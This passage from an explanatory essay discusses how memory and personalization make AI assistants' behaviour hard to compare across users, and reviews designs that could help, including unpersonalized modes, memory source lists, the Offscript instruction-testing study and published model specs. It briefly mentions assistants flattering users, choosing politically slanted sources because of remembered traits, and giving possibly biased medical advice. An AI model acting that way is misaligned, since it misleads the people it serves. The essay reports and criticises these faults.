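A fault that gives thousands of people slightly worse advice would almost certainly not count as a critical incident. Even if the total harm were large, it would not come from a single incident, and the developer might not know about it. Most of the faults that users complained about in Claude and ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 would also have fallen outside the definition. California lets members of the public report critical incidents too, but the same definition applies, and a user who gets one strange answer cannot show that it is part of a wider fault.

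## Product designs that keep users' experiences comparable

Audits and data requests mostly help researchers and regulators. An AI company could help users directly by changing its assistant to let them compare what it does for each of them. Several existing features partly allow this, though companies built most of them for privacy or convenience.

### Asking again without personalization

People can already repeat a question in an unpersonalized mode, such as ChatGPT's "Unpersonalized" temporary chat, although these modes don't remove the same things in every product. If two friends get different answers in their usual chats, they can both ask several more times in this mode. If the difference disappears, something the mode removed probably caused it. Otherwise, they can look for another cause, such as different models or locations. Before posting a fix, someone can also use this mode to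 check that it doesn't depend on what the assistant remembers about them.

Users can pool their unpersonalized answers to learn how an assistant normally responds. Suppose an assistant leaves out a certain warning in 10% of unpersonalized answers but in 30% of one user's personalized answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, she needs about 62 answers of each kind. If other people have already asked the question thousands of times and published the 10% figure, she needs only about 24 personalized answers. Pooled personalized answers can't provide this baseline, because the rate may differ between accounts. But somebody would have to collect the unpersonalized answers, and start again whenever the model changed.

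Conditions can still differ between users in this mode, since the company may be testing different versions on different accounts. A stricter mode, which is only an idea so far, would show the exact model version and let everyone select it for a few months. Staiman and Zhou, in The Scholarly Kitchen, also call for a mode that is genuinely isolated from a user's context. For now, they advise researchers to ask the same question in a personalized account, in a temporary chat and with a different model, and to check whether the answers differ only in tone or also in sources and conclusions.

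### A suspicious piece of medical advice

Consider an invented case. A woman tells ChatGPT that she has had a tight chest for two days, and it suggests stress and recommends rest. She suspects that it takes women's symptoms less seriously, so she asks again in an unpersonalized chat. This time it tells her to see a doctor promptly. (She should do that first and investigate later.)

So far she has learned very little. If ChatGPT recommends rest in 30% of all chats, regardless of what is in its memory, a second try will give the better advice 70% of the time.

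She therefore asks ten more times with personalization and ten without. She can use temporary chats for both, because OpenAI says users can choose before a temporary chat starts whether it draws on their existing memories, and neither kind adds new ones. She doesn't count the original answer, because it prompted the test. Suppose ChatGPT recommends rest in eight of the ten personalized chats and one of the ten unpersonalized ones. If personalization made no difference, a split at least this uneven in this direction would occur about 0.3% of the time.

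She can now be fairly confident that something the switch removed contributes to the milder advice. She can't tell what, because the switch removed everything at once. It could be a note that she is a woman, a note about panic attacks, or her own instruction to keep answers short.

She also does not know whether the advice is biased. If ChatGPT's memory records that a doctor examined her heart last week, the personalized answer may be better because it uses that information. To show bias, she would need to find out what advice ChatGPT gives a man with the same history. The test could not have ruled out bias either. If the fault had persisted without personalization, the model might have been inferring her sex from the way she wrote, or giving everyone the same bad advice.

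Her best next step is probably to stay in unpersonalized mode and add one remembered fact at a time to the question. If adding "I have had panic attacks" brings back the milder advice, she has a short test that reveals only one private fact and that anyone can repeat, once as a woman and once as a man. The test might not reproduce the fault, however, because Weeber and colleagues found that models can respond differently to a detail in a message than to the same detail in standing instructions.

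She still won't know how many other people get this advice. She may not try to find out, because asking health questions in unpersonalized mode solves her own problem. If she stops there, OpenAI never receives a report, and the fault remains for everyone else.

### Showing which memories shaped an answer

A list of the memories behind an answer would leave fewer possible causes to test. ChatGPT has shown such sources since May 2026, when OpenAI introduced them with its GPT-5.5 Instant model, VentureBeat reported. Users can open a listed chat or memory, correct it, or mark it as irrelevant.

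OpenAI warns that the list shown with a response may omit factors that shaped the answer, and a listed memory may have made no difference. Rerunning the answer several times without one chosen memory would help users tell whether that memory mattered, but Google's "Try without personalization" button removes all personalization at once.

Correcting an assistant's memory can also destroy evidence. If the woman deletes the note about panic attacks and the advice improves, she can tell others what fixed it, but nobody can reproduce the fault unless she kept a copy of the note.

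### Sharing a conversation with its configuration

None of the three largest assistants appears to offer a link that includes the full configuration behind a conversation: the model version, the date, the settings, and the instructions and memories the model received. Anyone who opened such a link could continue the chat with the assistant's memories of them switched off. This would give ordinary users roughly what Hagar's software gives researchers.

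Privacy is the obvious difficulty. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) recounts an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues, but a link that copied her memories could reveal it.

A shared configuration can identify a user even after names are removed. Suppose it contains seven independent details, each true of one person in ten. In a city region of 10 million people, only one person on average would fit all seven. A safer method is to remove details, rerun the question, and keep only the details needed to reproduce the fault. This protects privacy and narrows down the cause, but each step takes several tries because answers vary by chance.

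Some people avoid the problem by keeping their personal context in ordinary files. A reader of Staiman and Zhou's article described doing research with AI agents that read his notes but can't form memories automatically. He gets highly personalized replies, and he can see and copy the notes behind them. But he has to maintain the notes himself, a chore most users avoid by relying on automatic memory.

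### Testing custom instructions with Offscript

Custom instructions are the easiest part of a configuration to share, and Reddit users often post theirs. A reader can't easily tell whether a posted instruction works. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) presents an open-source program that tests this. An auditor model receives the instruction and converses with the model under test, adapting its questions to the replies. When a reply seems to break the instruction, the auditor flags the conversation for a person to review.

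The researchers used the program to test GPT-5 Chat on 65 instructions from Reddit about how to find or present information. The auditor flagged at least one conversation for about 85% of the instructions. Two experts then read the flagged conversations. Both saw a violation in 22% of them, and at least one did in 48%.

The model often failed to follow complicated instructions. One user wanted short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, but the model sometimes answered both in full. The auditor caused other flags by contradicting earlier instructions. It asked for three paragraphs after an instruction to be concise, and for American spellings after an instruction to use Australian ones.

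A user who posts an instruction could also post the conversations in which Offscript tested it, so that readers could see where it fails. But Offscript started only about two conversations per instruction, too few to measure how often an instruction works. It also tests instructions without anyone's memories, and running it takes some programming. Clark and colleagues want AI companies to build such tests into their products, perhaps using people's chat histories to choose relevant topics. Using those histories would make the results more useful to each person but harder to compare between people.

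### Moving memories to another assistant

Since March 2026, Google has offered a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. As Gaertner shows, the user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which replies with a summary of its saved memories, and then pastes that summary into Gemini.

The user can read that text, which may be the fullest account they have seen of what the assistant remembers about them. If a ChatGPT user pastes the same summary and question into unpersonalized chats with ChatGPT and Gemini, a difference in the answers is less likely to come from what each assistant remembers. But the summary doesn't show what the old assistant left out, which chats a statement came from, or how Gemini will choose and word memories later.

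Mistakes can also carry over from one assistant to another. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded that someone no longer has a gluten allergy, Gemini may repeat the error. The person might take the agreement between two companies' assistants as confirmation, although both rely on the same incorrect record.

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a workshop with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business, proposes a more transparent system. Each person would control one store of memories that different assistants could consult with permission. Every entry would show its origin, date and degree of certainty, and the system would keep what the user said separate from what a model inferred. A log would record which assistant read what, and when.

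With such a log, a user could check whether the assistant had received the note about panic attacks before giving its advice, but not whether the note changed that advice. The system is only a proposal, and Stanford HAI points out that the companies best placed to build it benefit from keeping memories where they are.

### Dated records of changes

Users who notice that an assistant has changed could look for the cause in a public list of updates. OpenAI dates each version of its rules for models and publishes a list of revisions, but these rules describe how it wants models to behave, and a model may follow a revision late or not at all. Anthropic published the dates of the three harmful changes to Claude Code only after it had investigated them. If a list had been available in March 2026, users could have learned from it that the default for reasoning had been lowered and how to undo the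 change. The list might also have kept Stella Laurenzo from blaming an update that, according to Anthropic, changed only the display.

A list of changes can still lead people to false explanations. If a company lists a change every three days, every complaint will begin within three days of one, so timing alone can't show that a change caused the problem. The list can also omit the change that matters. One of the 2025 Claude faults grew much worse after Anthropic made a routine adjustment to how it spread requests across its servers. Few people would have thought that adjustment worth announcing.

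A public list of changes to a personalized assistant doesn't cover changes in what it remembers about each user. OpenAI says ChatGPT rewrites this memory in the background, so the assistant can behave differently even when neither the company nor the user has changed a setting. Users would also need a private record of these changes. Some plans offer a version history, but only for saved memories, an older, explicit list, and not for the broader summary that ChatGPT now keeps up to date.

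### A few named profiles

A company could also personalize by profile instead of by person. It might offer ten published profiles, such as "brief" or "patient teacher", and no individual memory. Anyone could then switch to another user's profile to check a fault that user reported or try a fix they suggested. The company could sort complaints by profile, much as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to "Nerdy".

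Products already have something like profiles. In 2025 Claude offered styles such as "Concise" and "Formal", and Gemini has Gems, which Vonk describes as small variants of the assistant with a fixed brief. But companies offer these in addition to memory, so two people with the same style can still get different answers. Replacing memory with profiles is only a hypothetical option, and it would make assistants less useful, because no profile would include a particular user's allergy and some people would fit none of the profiles.

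*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) gives some idea of what users would lose without personalization. It uses estimates of people's preferences to compare ways of choosing among answers that different models had already written. Choosing the best answer for each question without knowing the user beat the single model with the highest average appeal in a predicted 54% of comparisons. Taking the user's preferences into account as well raised this to 65%.

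These are predictions, and people may prefer an answer because it flatters them. Zervas also found that stating the user's preferences in the prompt of the single best model worked about as well as picking among different models' answers for each user. A short text that the user can read, edit and post might therefore provide much of the benefit of personalization while making users' experiences easier to compare. It is unknown how much of that benefit ten profiles would provide.

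### Published limits on what may vary

Companies can also promise to keep some behavior the same across assistants while letting other behavior vary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, and lower levels can't override higher ones.

| Level | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Root** | Nobody, in any conversation | Not contributing to catastrophic risks |
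| **System** | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| **Developer** | Businesses that build on the model | Instructions for a business's own app |
| **User** | Users and businesses, by explicit request | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| **Guideline** | Users and businesses, even without an explicit request | Tone and style |

OpenAI promises that personalization in ChatGPT will never override any rule ranked above the guideline level. Memory may therefore make an answer friendlier, but not less truthful. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to keep the same promise but doesn't require it, so two companies' apps may differ in ways that two ChatGPT accounts shouldn't.

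In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision that reorganized the rules around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the levels of authority essentially unchanged. A new section covers memory and other context. KIberblick explains that, under this section, the model shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Someone who once complained about a long warning should therefore still get important warnings.

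Objectivity remains a strong default in OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and businesses may ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they want to hear. A model that picks more right-leaning news sources because its memory records that the user is a Republican seems to break this rule, even if the user is pleased.

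Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants, and sets firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Businesses can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits a business sets. For instance, a user can ask for harsh feedback. A business can restrict Claude to certain topics, but can't stop it from telling users when it won't help with something. The constitution covers the general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

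### Judging an answer without a second user

A public standard gives people a common reference even when their assistants behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that users can more easily tell a bug from intended behavior if they can read what the company intended. If ChatGPT tells someone something false to suit their opinions, they can call it a fault without finding anyone else who got the same answer. A public standard works best when one answer is enough to show the violation.

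Much of what users have found together can't be found by checking a single answer against a written rule. The advice on flexible hours in the study by Born and colleagues looks acceptable by itself, and only a comparison with the advice to men reveals a possible breach of a rule on fairness. OpenAI couldn't have written a rule about goblins before anyone noticed them. People also often disagree about whether an answer breaks a rule. In the Offscript study, when at least one expert saw a violation, the other agreed less than half the time, even though both judged the answer against the same written instruction. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's rules have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

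Users may also not know that there is anything to judge. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the new section tells the model to work in remembered context silently or naturally when possible. KIberblick notes that if users ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and accurately. But users have to think to ask, and a model can't reliably explain what the harness left out of the text it received.

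Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Anthropic promises to be open about the differences, for instance in the system cards it publishes with new models. OpenAI notes that its rules describe the model and not the whole product, which includes memory and custom instructions. If the software around the model retrieves the wrong note, ChatGPT can give bad advice even though the model followed every rule.

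A written standard can make observations of what assistants do easier to interpret, though it can't replace them. OpenAI has released test scenarios for its rules, with a few examples for each rule. Outsiders could run the same scenarios with different memories added and count how often each memory leads to a violation. Because they would compare each answer with a published rule, they wouldn't have to decide which user's answer was normal.
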